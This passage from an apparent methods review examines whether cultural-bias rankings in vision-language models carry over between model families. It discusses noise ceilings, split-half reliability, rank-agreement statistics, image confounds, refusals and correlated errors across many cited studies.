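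Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the drop depends more on family than on size. It shrank steadily as models got larger in Qwen2.5-VL, but not in InternVL3.5. Their table only loosely supports that conclusion. Among the 18 models that share a family with at least one other, family accounts for about a third of the variation in the drop and size for about a fifth. Two Qwen3.6 models of similar size had drops of 0.137 and 0.414. They suggest the second drop was larger because that model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the InternVL3.5 model with the same design had the smallest drop in its family.

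The models differed in how readily they chose "unknown", and failing to recognise the people doesn't explain the differences in their fairness scores. In a check on seven models, all picked out the person with the relevant attribute 91 to 93% of the time, yet their scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.90. When they chose a person instead of "unknown", they picked the stereotypical one 77% of the time on average. The families shared a direction of bias but differed greatly in how often their answers showed it. Instruction and preference training is a plausible cause of that difference, but Melange doesn't test it.

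### Stable families and changing versions

Rezaei and colleagues also report that the order of bias categories is stable across model sizes within a family. Models were fairest on race and religion and tended to be least fair on age and appearance. They attribute this to each family's vision encoder and later training. But race and religion came out fairest across all 23 models, so the order is hardly specific to any one family. Models may more easily recognise questions as traps when they concern race or religion, or developers may all train their models to be careful about these subjects.

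This stability seems to conflict with Howard and colleagues' finding that two Qwen versions differed about as much as separate families. The conflict arises partly because Melange counts Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6 as four families, so a profile can be stable within each release and still change from one release to the next.

The two studies also rank different things. Melange ranks categories such as age and religion, of which only race and religion are close to culture. Howard and colleagues rank settings within a category, such as a church and a mosque. A model could stay most cautious about religion as a whole while changing which religion it associates with authority.

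A study could investigate this by testing several sizes of each Qwen release on the same religions or countries. If the orderings agree more within releases than between them, the cause is probably something the developer sets once per release, such as the data, the encoder or the later training. To find out which, researchers would have to retrain the models, changing one of these at a time.

Refusal rules can change even more abruptly. For example, Gemma 4 declined nearly all the questions about values that Gemma 3 had answered. On Melange, a model that learns to choose "unknown" more often scores better, even if it would still pick the same person whenever it answers. Two families with the same underlying orderings can therefore look very different because one refuses more.

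## When does a low correlation reflect noise and not a real difference?

Two models whose true rankings of cultures match can still produce a low ρ, because each measured ranking is based on a limited number of items and cultures. Refusals, mismatched question formats and incidental details of the pictures can also lower ρ. A low ρ alone therefore doesn't show that a bias fails to carry over between model families.

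### How unreliable scores shrink a correlation

Reliability can be read as a share: of all the differences between cultures in a model's scores, it is the part that would reappear on a fresh set of items. At a reliability of 1 the differences are all real, and at 0 they are all chance. If the chance errors in two models' scores are unrelated, then roughly

observed ρ = true ρ × √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

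Noise lowers the expected correlation between two models' scores to the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true orderings correlate at 0.8 and each model's scores have a reliability of 0.5, that square root is 0.5 and the expected ρ is only 0.4. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this relationship is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

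More items per culture raise reliability, and so do wider gaps between cultures:

reliability = variance of the true scores / (variance of the true scores + variance from chance)

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 photographs per culture. One model's true accuracy is spread evenly from 79% to 81% across the cultures, and the other's from 50% to 90%. Both models rank the cultures in the same order, so the true correlation (ρ) is 1. But their reliabilities are about 0.02 and 0.87, so the expected observed correlation is only about 0.13. A model with almost no bias will therefore seem to have a different pattern of bias from every other model.

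### Split-half reliability as a ceiling

Researchers can estimate reliability from data they already have. They randomly divide each culture's photographs into two halves, score the model on each half, and correlate the two sets of culture scores. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier. Each half has only half the photographs, so the result r understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

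reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

A split-half correlation of 0.60 thus becomes a reliability of 0.75. The halves have to contain different photographs, because asking about the same photographs twice only measures how much the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

The square root in the first formula is then the highest correlation to expect between two models, even if their true orderings are identical. An observed ρ of 0.40 is close to perfect agreement if that value is 0.45, but far from it if the value is 0.95.

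Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used such a ceiling to show that a near-zero correlation was real. Their study is text-only and not about culture. They put thousands of nonsense words before exam questions and measured how much each of eight models' accuracy changed on each question. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02).

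However, each model's changes were fairly reproducible. The split-half correlation averaged 0.73, and every model's reliability was at least 0.75 after the Spearman–Brown correction. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore have shown up as at least 0.22, so the models did differ in which questions threw them off.

The same study had less power on a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The split-half correlations there were 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.26 for gpt-oss-120b, so even if the two models had identical patterns, the correlation between them would have been only about 0.39, which would have looked like weak agreement.

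Noise in human ratings also puts a ceiling on the correlation between models and people. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared vision-language models' predictions of viewers' emotions with people's ratings. In one image set, ratings of how arousing a picture is correlated at only 0.69 between two random halves of the raters. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 56 to 68% of the ceiling for arousal, compared with 98% or more for joy, sadness and disgust. Disagreement among the raters therefore explains only part of the low score for arousal.

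### Correcting a correlation can make it worse

Dividing an observed ρ by its noise ceiling corrects for the shrinkage that noise causes, so an observed 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.50 becomes 0.80. However, the ceiling is calculated from reliabilities that are themselves estimates, and if it happens to fall near zero, the division gives absurd results.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how hard training pictures are for an image classifier, separately for each of 100 classes. After they corrected for noise in the measures, the correlations in 70 classes fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the corrected correlation has an infinite expected squared error even if researchers estimate the reliabilities from separate training runs.

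Their alternative is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which keeps the correction small. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time with 50 units and 94% of the time with 20. With 500 units, it usually applied the correction and more than halved the squared error.

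Most cultural studies have fewer than 50 cultures, which is usually too few to support a correction when reliabilities are low. Reporting the uncorrected ρ next to its ceiling is then more honest. A correction is safe when reliabilities are high, but it changes little.

### How uncertain is ρ itself?

Even perfectly reliable scores leave another source of error, because the cultures in a study are a sample of those it could have included. A standard approximation for the 95% interval converts ρ to

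z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of cultures, and converts both ends back. For an observed ρ of 0.30, the intervals are:

| Number of cultures | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.51 to 0.83 |
| 10 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 211 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

A ρ of 0.30 across 10 cultures is compatible with anything from strong agreement to moderately opposed orderings, while the same ρ across 100 cultures rules out both. Intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider than these, and the approximation is rough for very small sets of cultures.

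Too few cultures therefore scatter ρ in both directions, whereas too few items pull it towards zero.

### Ten bias tests that rank models differently

The most thorough study of noise in bias rankings is text-only and mostly about gender. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The tests measured stereotypes about occupations in different ways. In one, the model had to invent a person with a given job. In another, it had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, and in another, it had to choose between two equally qualified candidates.

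Eight of the ten tests detected bias, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Guey and colleagues then asked whether those eight agreed on which models were most biased. They measured this with Kendall's W, which extends rank agreement from two rankings to many. If m tests each rank n models without ties, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

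where R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 when all the tests give the same ranking, because the top model then collects only first places and the bottom model only last places. When the tests are unrelated, the sums come out similar and W is close to 1/m.

Kendall's W was 0.07 (p = 0.83), slightly below the 0.12 expected by chance from eight tests and equivalent to an average ρ of about −0.06 between pairs of tests. A buyer who used one test to find the least biased model would have learned almost nothing about the results of the other seven.

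Most of the tests were also too unreliable to rank these models. The pronoun test (WinoBias) had a reliability of 0.57 and the hiring test 0.56, but the others ranged from 0.39 down to negative values. A negative value means that the two halves of a test tended to rank the models in opposite orders. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.11 and 0.04 can be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.07, even if they measure the same thing.

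Guey and colleagues suspected that the models were too alike, so they added six older or smaller ones. This widened the differences between models, and some reliabilities rose. The persona test went from 0.39 to 0.71, and their own test, BiasLab, from 0.11 to 0.22. But agreement between the tests (W) remained low, at 0.13 for all sixteen models on the six tests they could compare and 0.11 for the six added models alone. Neither value was significant. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

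The added models don't establish that, though it may be right. With reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22, the highest correlation to expect between the persona test and BiasLab is still only about 0.40. The correlations for two other tests in the comparison stayed negative, and the two most reliable tests were missing because Guey and colleagues didn't run them on the weaker models.

The direction of the biases is better evidence. Models leaned towards men when inventing people and interpreting pronouns, but towards women when forced to pick a job candidate. Across the nine models with published scores on both of the most reliable tests, the two tests' rankings correlate at about −0.61 when models are ranked by size of bias, and at about +0.54 when they are ranked from most male-leaning to most female-leaning. Models that leaned further towards men on pronouns tended to lean less towards women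 in hiring, so they looked more biased on the first test and less biased on the second. Neither correlation is significant with nine models, but the correlation changed from negative to positive when the scores kept their sign.

### What carries over to rankings of cultures

Guey and colleagues' W of 0.07 measures how well different tests agree when ranking models, so it is no evidence that models rank cultures differently. Testing transfer requires correlating different models' rankings of cultures. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* did this for Chinese regions and found high agreement between models in text-only tests.

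The effect of a narrow range does carry over. Ten similar models were hard to rank, and ten cultures that a model treats similarly will be too. Adding cultures that the model treats very differently should raise reliability, just as adding weaker models did. A low ρ is therefore more likely across five neighbouring countries than across five distant ones, even with the same two models.

The arithmetic for the number of items carries over as well. To raise reliability from r to a target t, a test needs k times as many items, where

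k = t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t))

Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. If 100 photographs per culture give a reliability of 0.5, a study would need 400 per culture to reach 0.8.

### When a model disagrees with itself

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested ten models on regional vocabulary, using only text. People in Spain call a car a *coche*, for example, while many Latin Americans call it a *carro*. In one format, the model played someone from a given country and said whether that person would usually use a particular word. In the other, it picked from a list all the words that person would use. Each format ranks the 21 countries by how well the model knows their vocabulary.

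The two rankings correlated below 0.20 for six of the ten models. The correlation was 0.04 for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was the most consistent, at 0.83, followed by GPT-4o at 0.59.

When different models were tested with the same format, the correlations between their country rankings ranged from slightly negative to 0.91, for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B on the lists. Llama's list ranking was far closer to Mistral's than to its own ranking in the other format. If two teams had tested these models with different formats, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the question format for a difference between model families.

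Sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the two formats, since each country had hundreds of questions in both. Equatorial Guinea came last on average in the yes-or-no format and third on the lists. Kawasaki suggests that models have seen little text from Equatorial Guinea, so they do worse when judging a word alone, but can choose well from a list because the country shares much of its vocabulary with Spain. The formats also differed in their vocabulary items and scoring, so we can't attribute the disagreement to the form of the question alone.

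A model's agreement with itself is a useful baseline for judging its agreement with other models. *Lost in Translation* (2026) similarly recommends that studies comparing bias scores across languages measure how large a difference the same procedure produces when the language doesn't change. Its survey of earlier work found no study that had reported this.

### Pictures add their own confounds

Vision-language models can also react to parts of a picture unrelated to the group under study. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested this for gender in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They asked models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" about photographs of women and men, and measured how much the rate of yes answers differed between the two. Then they altered the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender.

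Small changes to the photographs had large effects on the bias scores. Slightly blurring the background shifted mPLUG-Owl3's score by 175% on one set of photographs, and blacking out 10% of the objects shifted Qwen2-VL's by 41% on another. Changing the lighting had much less effect. Objects and backgrounds differ between photographs of women and men. A classifier given only a list of the objects could predict the person's gender 71 to 81% of the time. Lighting did not help predict gender in most of the photograph sets.

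The percentages are relative to the original gap, which was often small, so they make the changes in behaviour look larger than they are. If a model outputs "yes" 1 percentage point more often for men, a 175% shift moves that gap by 1.75 points. But small changes are enough to reorder a ranking. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model in its comparison to the second most biased after Hirota and colleagues blacked out some objects.

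Photographs from different countries differ in their objects and backgrounds as well as in difficulty. Suppose one model relies on street signs and another on clothing. If the photographs from Peru contain many signs and those from Bolivia few, the models may rank the two countries differently, even though each has learned equally much about both. This difference between the models is real, but it comes from the cues they use and not from how they treat the two countries. It would reappear on the same photographs, so split-half reliability may not reveal the problem. Repeating the test with slightly altered photographs would help detect it. If blurring the backgrounds changes one model's ranking of cultures about as much as switching to another model does, the low ρ is weak evidence that the models differ in cultural bias.

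### Scores that barely vary, and answers that are missing

Some models give nearly the same answer to every question, so their scores barely differ between countries. In Kawasaki's yes-or-no format, Ministral 3 8B answered yes to about 88% of the questions. A model that always answered yes would score 0.67 for every country, and 19 of Ministral's 21 scores fell between 0.64 and 0.68. Its ranking correlated at only 0.04 with GPT-4o's, but a ranking based on such small differences was very unlikely to correlate well with any other.

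Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, said yes to only about 1% of the questions and scored zero for 15 of the 21 countries. Those 15 are tied, so its ranking orders only the other six. With that many ties, ρ can't exceed about 0.80 against any ranking without ties, even if the underlying orders are the same. On the lists, where it couldn't answer no, Claude scored well above chance, so the zeros mostly reflect a bias against answering yes.

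A neutral answer option has the same effect in bias tests. The two tests in Guey and colleagues' study that detected almost no bias offered "unknown" or "equal" as an answer, and the models nearly always chose it. On one of these tests, the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time. The test's apparent reliability was 0.39 with Gemini included and almost zero without it. Reliability estimates therefore need to be checked for outliers, which for cultures means recalculating the estimate without the most extreme culture.

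Refusals remove more data on some topics than on others. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every hiring question about gender and gave no usable answer to those about age, but it refused only 8% of those about social class. Because of missing scores like these, Guey and colleagues could compare only seven of their ten models on age, the one topic on which the tests agreed significantly (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). The agreement was no longer significant when they removed the tests that had drawn mostly neutral answers.

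The share of missing answers can also vary by culture. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine vision-language models to identify the culture, period, origin and maker of 750 museum objects from photographs. Pixtral-12B failed to return a readable answer for 24% of the East Asian objects but only 2% of those from the Americas. Its average score was 60% for East Asia and 48% for the ancient Mediterranean. Those averages leave out the failures, and counting them as wrong would shrink the gap to about 3 points.

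*Pothen* also shows that a ranking based on rare successes is unstable. The paper ranked the nine models by how often they got every detail of an object right, once using human scores and once using an automated judge's scores of the same answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.283, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.912. This is weak evidence that people and the judge disagree, because each model had only 50 to 75 answers in the comparison and at most five complete successes, so one more success could move a model several places. Ranking the models by individual details, which gave many more data points, raised the correlation to 0.650. Both figures compare rankings of models, not of cultures, but a cultural study that counts rare events, such as openly hostile descriptions, would have the same problem.

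### High correlations can be noise too

The formula for shrinkage assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If the errors are correlated, they add to ρ:

observed ρ = true ρ × √(reliability A × reliability B) + error correlation × √((1 − reliability A) × (1 − reliability B))

If the true ρ were zero, the reliabilities were 0.5 and the errors correlated at 0.6, the observed ρ would be 0.30. Similarly, Li and Ni found in a simulation that an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by about 0.15.

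When models are scored on the same photographs, happening to pick hard ones makes their rankings look more alike than they would on new photographs. Scoring one model on half of the photographs and the other model on the rest partly corrects this. It removes the similarity that comes from sharing a chance selection, but not the effect of a flaw that runs through all the photographs, such as a source that only has blurred pictures of one country.

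The scoring method can also make models' rankings similar. Kawasaki first scored models on his lists by the overlap between their choices and the correct words. He also scored a baseline that always picked the first few words. Under this measure, the country rankings of eight of the ten models correlated significantly with the baseline's, some above 0.80, probably because lists with more correct words are easier to match by chance. That shared resemblance to the baseline would by itself make the models' rankings similar.

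Adjusting for chance removed most of this alignment, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B then ranked the countries significantly *unlike* the baseline. Some of the 0.91 correlation between these two models, the highest in the study, may therefore come from the adjustment.

When one automated judge scores every model, its bias can also look like the models' bias. Using a different judge for each model would be worse, because judges differ in which models they favour. In *Pothen*, human scorers ranked Qwen3-VL-32B eighth of the nine models on a sample of answers, but one of the four candidate judges, itself a Qwen model, ranked it first. It is sounder to have several judges score every model and then to check whether the ranking of cultures stays the same across judges.

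The models' regional scores in *Pothen* agree strongly, but some of that agreement probably comes from the choice of objects. All nine models scored highest on East Asia. Five of them, from the Qwen, Pixtral, GPT and Claude families, ranked all four regions identically, with the ancient Mediterranean second, Europe third and the Americas last. This may reflect transfer between closed and open-weight families, but all the models also saw the same objects and had the same judge. East Asia was the only region without sculptures, and many of the American objects imitated European styles, so models often took them for European.

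### Checking a low ρ, step by step

The order of these checks matters, because a failure at an early step makes the later ones meaningless.

1. Confirm that both models saw the same pictures and questions, in the same format and language, and that the same people or judges scored them. If not, the low ρ may come from the test.
2. Count refusals, unreadable answers and neutral answers for each culture. If they vary between cultures, recalculate ρ with the missing answers counted as wrong, where there is a right answer, and again with only the items both models answered.
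3. Look at the spread of each model's scores. If most cultures are tied or nearly tied, the model has no ordering to compare.
4. Estimate each model's split-half reliability on different pictures, and work out the ceiling. If either reliability is close to zero, the comparison can't show agreement or disagreement.
5. Calculate the interval for ρ and compare its upper end with the ceiling. For a ρ of 0.30 with 10 cultures and reliabilities of 0.5, the upper end is 0.78 and the ceiling 0.50, so the true orderings could be identical. With 100 cultures and reliabilities of 0.9, the upper end is 0.47 and the ceiling 0.90, so the orderings almost certainly differ.
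6. Test each model against itself, with a second question format and with slightly altered pictures. If a model agrees with itself no better than with the other model, the difference lies in the questions or the pictures at least as much as in the models.
7. Repeat the comparison on new pictures of the same cultures. If the same cultures change places again, the two models most likely do rank them differently.

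## What can be concluded from a study of one model?

A study of one vision-language model can show how that model treats the cultures included in the study. How well the results predict another model's bias depends mostly on how closely the ranking of cultures by bias in one model correlates with the ranking in the other. This correlation is easier to judge when it is expressed as a rate of correct predictions.

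### Turning ρ into a prediction

Suppose model A does worse on culture X than on culture Y. How often will model B also do worse on X? Averaged over all pairs of cultures, the answer is the pairwise agreement between the two models. If their scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), we can work it out from ρ in two steps, with angles in radians:

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

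pairwise agreement = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The steps combine two standard results for normal data, ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2) in large samples and τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), both listed in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010).

Under the same statistical model, if model A's scores for two cultures are g standard deviations apart, model B puts them in the same order with probability Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²))), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

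| ρ | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, pairs two standard deviations apart in model A | Possible range for all pairs if the scores aren't normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 52% | 54% | 36–69% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 68% | 43–77% |
| 0.56 | 70% | 84% | 53–85% |
| 0.90 | 86% | over 99% | 78–97% |

The first three values are among the correlations that Cherep and colleagues measured between models' rankings of image features, and 0.90 is about the highest correlation between pairs of models in text-only tests of regions. With a ρ of 0.30, 60 predictions in a hundred are correct, only ten more than a coin toss would get right. Unless ρ is close to zero, predictions about cultures that are far apart in model A's ranking are more likely to be correct than predictions about cultures that are close together.

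The normal assumption is less restrictive than it seems. Meyer (2009) explains in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* that we can separate the link between two variables from the shape of each one's distribution. Rank measures depend only on the link, so the assumption can hold however lopsided each model's accuracies are. It fails if, for example, two models agree on a few cultures where both have very low accuracy and on nothing else. The last column uses the wide limits that Xu and colleagues give for any large set of rankings. In the six-culture examples at the start, both pairs of rankings had a pairwise agreement of 80%, but the formula gives 82% for the pair with a ρ of 0.83 and 74% for the pair with a ρ of 0.66.

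Finally, a measured ρ predicts model B's measured ordering, including whatever noise is in it.

### What one model supports for each kind of transfer

One biased model is enough to refute the claim that all vision-language models treat cultures alike, but it is poor evidence that most are biased. Even if researchers had picked the model at random, the share of models with the bias could be as low as 5%, because a random pick would then still show it one time in twenty. If six randomly chosen models all showed it, the same reasoning would put the share at 61% or more. Other cultural biases are probably common, but the evidence for that comes from other studies, where nearly every panel of models shows some.

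A study of one model can predict which of two named cultures another model will do worse on, with roughly the odds in the table. That direction can carry over even when most of the ranking doesn't. Suppose two models both do worse on the same two of ten cultures than on the other eight, but their rankings within each group are unrelated. They would agree on all 16 pairs that cross the two groups and on about half of the other 29, for a pairwise agreement of about 68%. Either model's results would correctly predict the other's two worst cultures, but not its ranking within either group.

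A study of one model can produce a ranking of cultures by measured bias, which can then be tested in other models. The study itself gives no evidence about whether the ranking carries over, because it has no second ranking to compare. Anyone who generalises from it is relying on a correlation between models that was measured elsewhere.

A study of one model helps least in estimating the size of the bias in another. If the two models' scores across cultures correlate at ρ = 0.30, a culture two standard deviations below model A's average should be only about 0.6 standard deviations below model B's, so the worst-served culture in one model will usually look less extreme in the next. The 0.6 is in units of model B's own standard deviation, which may be much larger or smaller than model A's.

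None of this weakens the result for the model the researchers tested. A museum that captions its collection with Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs a reliable measurement of that model on similar pictures, and it doesn't matter whether Gemini has the same bias. But the measurement must be of the exact version the museum uses, with similar prompts and settings.

### When the average describes none of the models

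Averaging over several models may not solve the problem, because it can produce a pattern that no individual model has. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* contains a text-only example in which three models played 63 survey personas from three countries and rated how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The bias score is the distance between a model's answers and those of real respondents, from 0 (identical) to 1.

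| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |
| Average of the three | 0.269 | 0.280 | 0.310 |

The average scores for the best and worst countries differ by only 0.04, while the gap within each model is 0.11 to 0.15. The average happens to rank the countries in the same order as Bielik does, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that any of the models treats the three countries about equally.

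A model-by-culture interaction is the part of a score that remains after we account for how biased the model is overall and how hard the country is overall. If those two effects just added up, Qwen's score for China would be about 0.34. It is 0.436, so the interaction adds about 0.10. The test statistic for the interaction, F = 26.38, compares departures like this one with the variation between personas, and would be around 1 if the departures were due only to chance. The table also shows that the orderings differ, which F alone can't show. China has the lowest score in Bielik and the highest in Qwen.

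Gemma's score of 0.199 for China is doubtful. According to the paper, Gemma answers close to 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. The Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so such answers would give a distance of at least 0.47. The contrast between Bielik and Qwen doesn't depend on this score, but it comes from a single question about religion, and a different question could give a different pattern.

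### Equal size, different pattern

Two models can also have the same amount of bias and react differently to the same change. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* asked three text-only models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, in prompts written as if by users from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the author then subtracted a score for each country's values, based on the World Values Survey.

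| Model | Average gap from local values | Gap for Japan | Change when the prompt is in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.89 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.92 | −0.18 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 | −0.79 | +0.14 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost equally individualist on average. Both versions of the prompt in the last column named the user's country, so only the language changed. Claude's advice became more collectivist (p = 0.017), while GPT-5.4's did not change significantly (p = 0.097). Language may still affect GPT-5.4, because its shift was about two thirds as large as Gemini's, which was significant. The safer conclusion is that Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions. A team that tested only Claude might recommend prompting in the user's language to reduce the individualist lean, but this would increase the lean in Gemini.

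The direction of the bias seems to carry over better. All three models were more individualist than local values on average, and all three were less so for Japan. But some of this agreement comes from subtracting each country's survey score from the model's score. Nigeria's survey score is 1.94 and Japan's is 4.07, so a model whose advice scored 3.9 for every country would look too individualist for Nigeria and slightly too collectivist for Japan.

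### Why six agreeing models are fewer than six confirmations

Researchers choose models for a panel that are popular and easy to run, and many of these models are related, so the panel is not a random sample of models.

Some of the relationships come from distillation, or training one model on another's answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve text-only models derived from two that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and found traces of R1 in all twelve, even after other teams had trained them further. Another model in the study was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an open-weight model can inherit traits from two closed families.

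The developer's name doesn't always reveal links between models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, which is a reason to expect more dependence between models as they improve.

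A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much such dependence matters. If the errors of N models correlate with each other at c on average, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured c for 15 open-weight text models that estimated quantities, such as how many objects fit in a container. Errors by different models correlated at 0.59. At that level, six models count as about 1.5 and thirty as 1.65, and no number of models would ever count as more than 1.7. Models from the same family weren't detectably more alike than models from different ones, so choosing one model per family may not help much.

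The value of c could well be lower for cultural bias in vision-language models. If c were 0.30, six models would count as 2.4. As a rough illustration, if six agreeing models counted as 1.5, the share of models with the bias would be at least 14%, compared with at least 61% if they counted as six.

Models also resemble each other on questions with no right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) had sixteen text models from ten families interpret psychotherapy cases. By its measure, the panel produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct interpretations per case, compared with 1.43 from running one model repeatedly. Which model stood out most depended on which others were on the panel, so a model's status as an outlier reflects the comparison as much as the model itself. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers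 in 96 categories, and in 28 of them a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four text models on a cultural topic, using roughly 3,000 items about ten features of 300 writing systems. All four models were wrong on the same 172 items. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this overlap, because even if each model had been wrong on 40% of the items, unrelated errors would have coincided on only about 77. Unusually hard items or mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the excess.

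Correlated errors can be weak evidence of a shared bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened and the forecasts were completely unrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the errors would still correlate at 0.80.

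If six models share a bias because they learned from the same web images, a seventh model trained on those images will probably have it too. The shared training data makes the six more useful for predicting the seventh's bias before someone deploys it. They are much weaker evidence about a model trained on different data.

### A fix for one model can fail on the next

In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), Seo tested vision-language models as judges that choose which of several generated images to show a user. Each of the 300 requests described a cultural scene, such as a family lunch in Chile, and came with three or four candidate images that people had already rated from 0 to 1. Each judge saw every set of images in three orders.

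Qwen3-VL-4B often picked whichever image came first. Seo therefore tried accepting a choice only if the judge picked the same image in all three orders, and then repeated the test with the larger Qwen3-VL-8B.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the first image (28% by chance) | 49% | 27% |
| Requests the filter keeps | 40% | 57% |
| Gain in rating over a random choice, all requests | 0.039 | 0.097 |
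| Gain on requests the filter keeps | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Gain on requests the filter rejects | −0.030 | 0.068 |

With the 4B judge, the filter removed choices that were worse than random. The 8B judge hardly favoured the first image, so the filter had little to correct, and most of the choices it rejected were good. If the system shows a random image whenever the filter rejects a choice, the overall gain rises from 0.039 to 0.057 with the 4B judge but falls from 0.097 to 0.067 with the 8B judge. If a person handled the rejected requests instead, the filter might still be worth using with both judges, since the choices it keeps are better on average.

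Seo added the 8B test after the main experiment, so it is exploratory. But the two judges are different sizes of the same release, which is close to the most favourable case for transfer.

Retraining has a similar problem. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* fine-tuned two of its models with the same recipe, each on the five personas it had matched worst. Bielik's bias on its five fell by 16.8%, while Qwen's rose by 13.9%, though the rise wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Bielik's five personas were all American and Qwen's were Chinese, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone. Retraining also raised Bielik's bias on Chinese personas by about 50%, and its five worst-matched personas were then all Chinese.

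### The case for studying one model

The best argument for studying a single model is that it leaves room to test each result more thoroughly. Seo checked whether the 4B judge's preference for the first image came from the test itself by simplifying the answer format, replacing the letter labels with arbitrary codes and adding a fourth order. The preference persisted after each change. A study of many models with one prompt each would have found the preference without ruling out these explanations.

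Studying one model in depth also improves the measurement, and a team with a fixed budget may prefer one reliable ordering to four noisy ones. This argument is weaker when the main cost is collecting photographs, because every further model can use the same ones. The 4B judge made Seo's 900 decisions in a little over an hour on one machine. Cost is a better reason for testing only one model when people have to score every answer or the experiment involves retraining.

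Some experiments also need access to a model's internals. Zhao and colleagues could switch off culture-sensitive neurons only because they had the models' weights. Even open weights aren't always enough. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* left Gemma out of the fine-tuning because the software that ran it didn't expose its weights in a usable form.

A study of one model can offer an explanation to test on others. The claim that the filter improves results failed on the next model. The narrower claim that it helps judges that favour the first image fits both of Seo's judges, and anyone can check a new judge for that tendency before paying for human ratings. This explanation could still fail on a third judge, but it predicts which judges the filter should help.

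A study of one model, however detailed, can't separate a bias that many models share from one peculiar to that model. Both affect the score for each culture, and testing more photographs only measures their combined effect more precisely. Separating them requires at least a second model, and if that model is built on the same encoder, language model or training answers, it may have the same peculiarities.

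## How should a comparison across families be reported?

Readers need enough detail to recompute the correlation between any two models and to judge how much of it could be noise. Few studies of cultural bias provide that detail. The table lists what researchers should publish and the mistake each item prevents.

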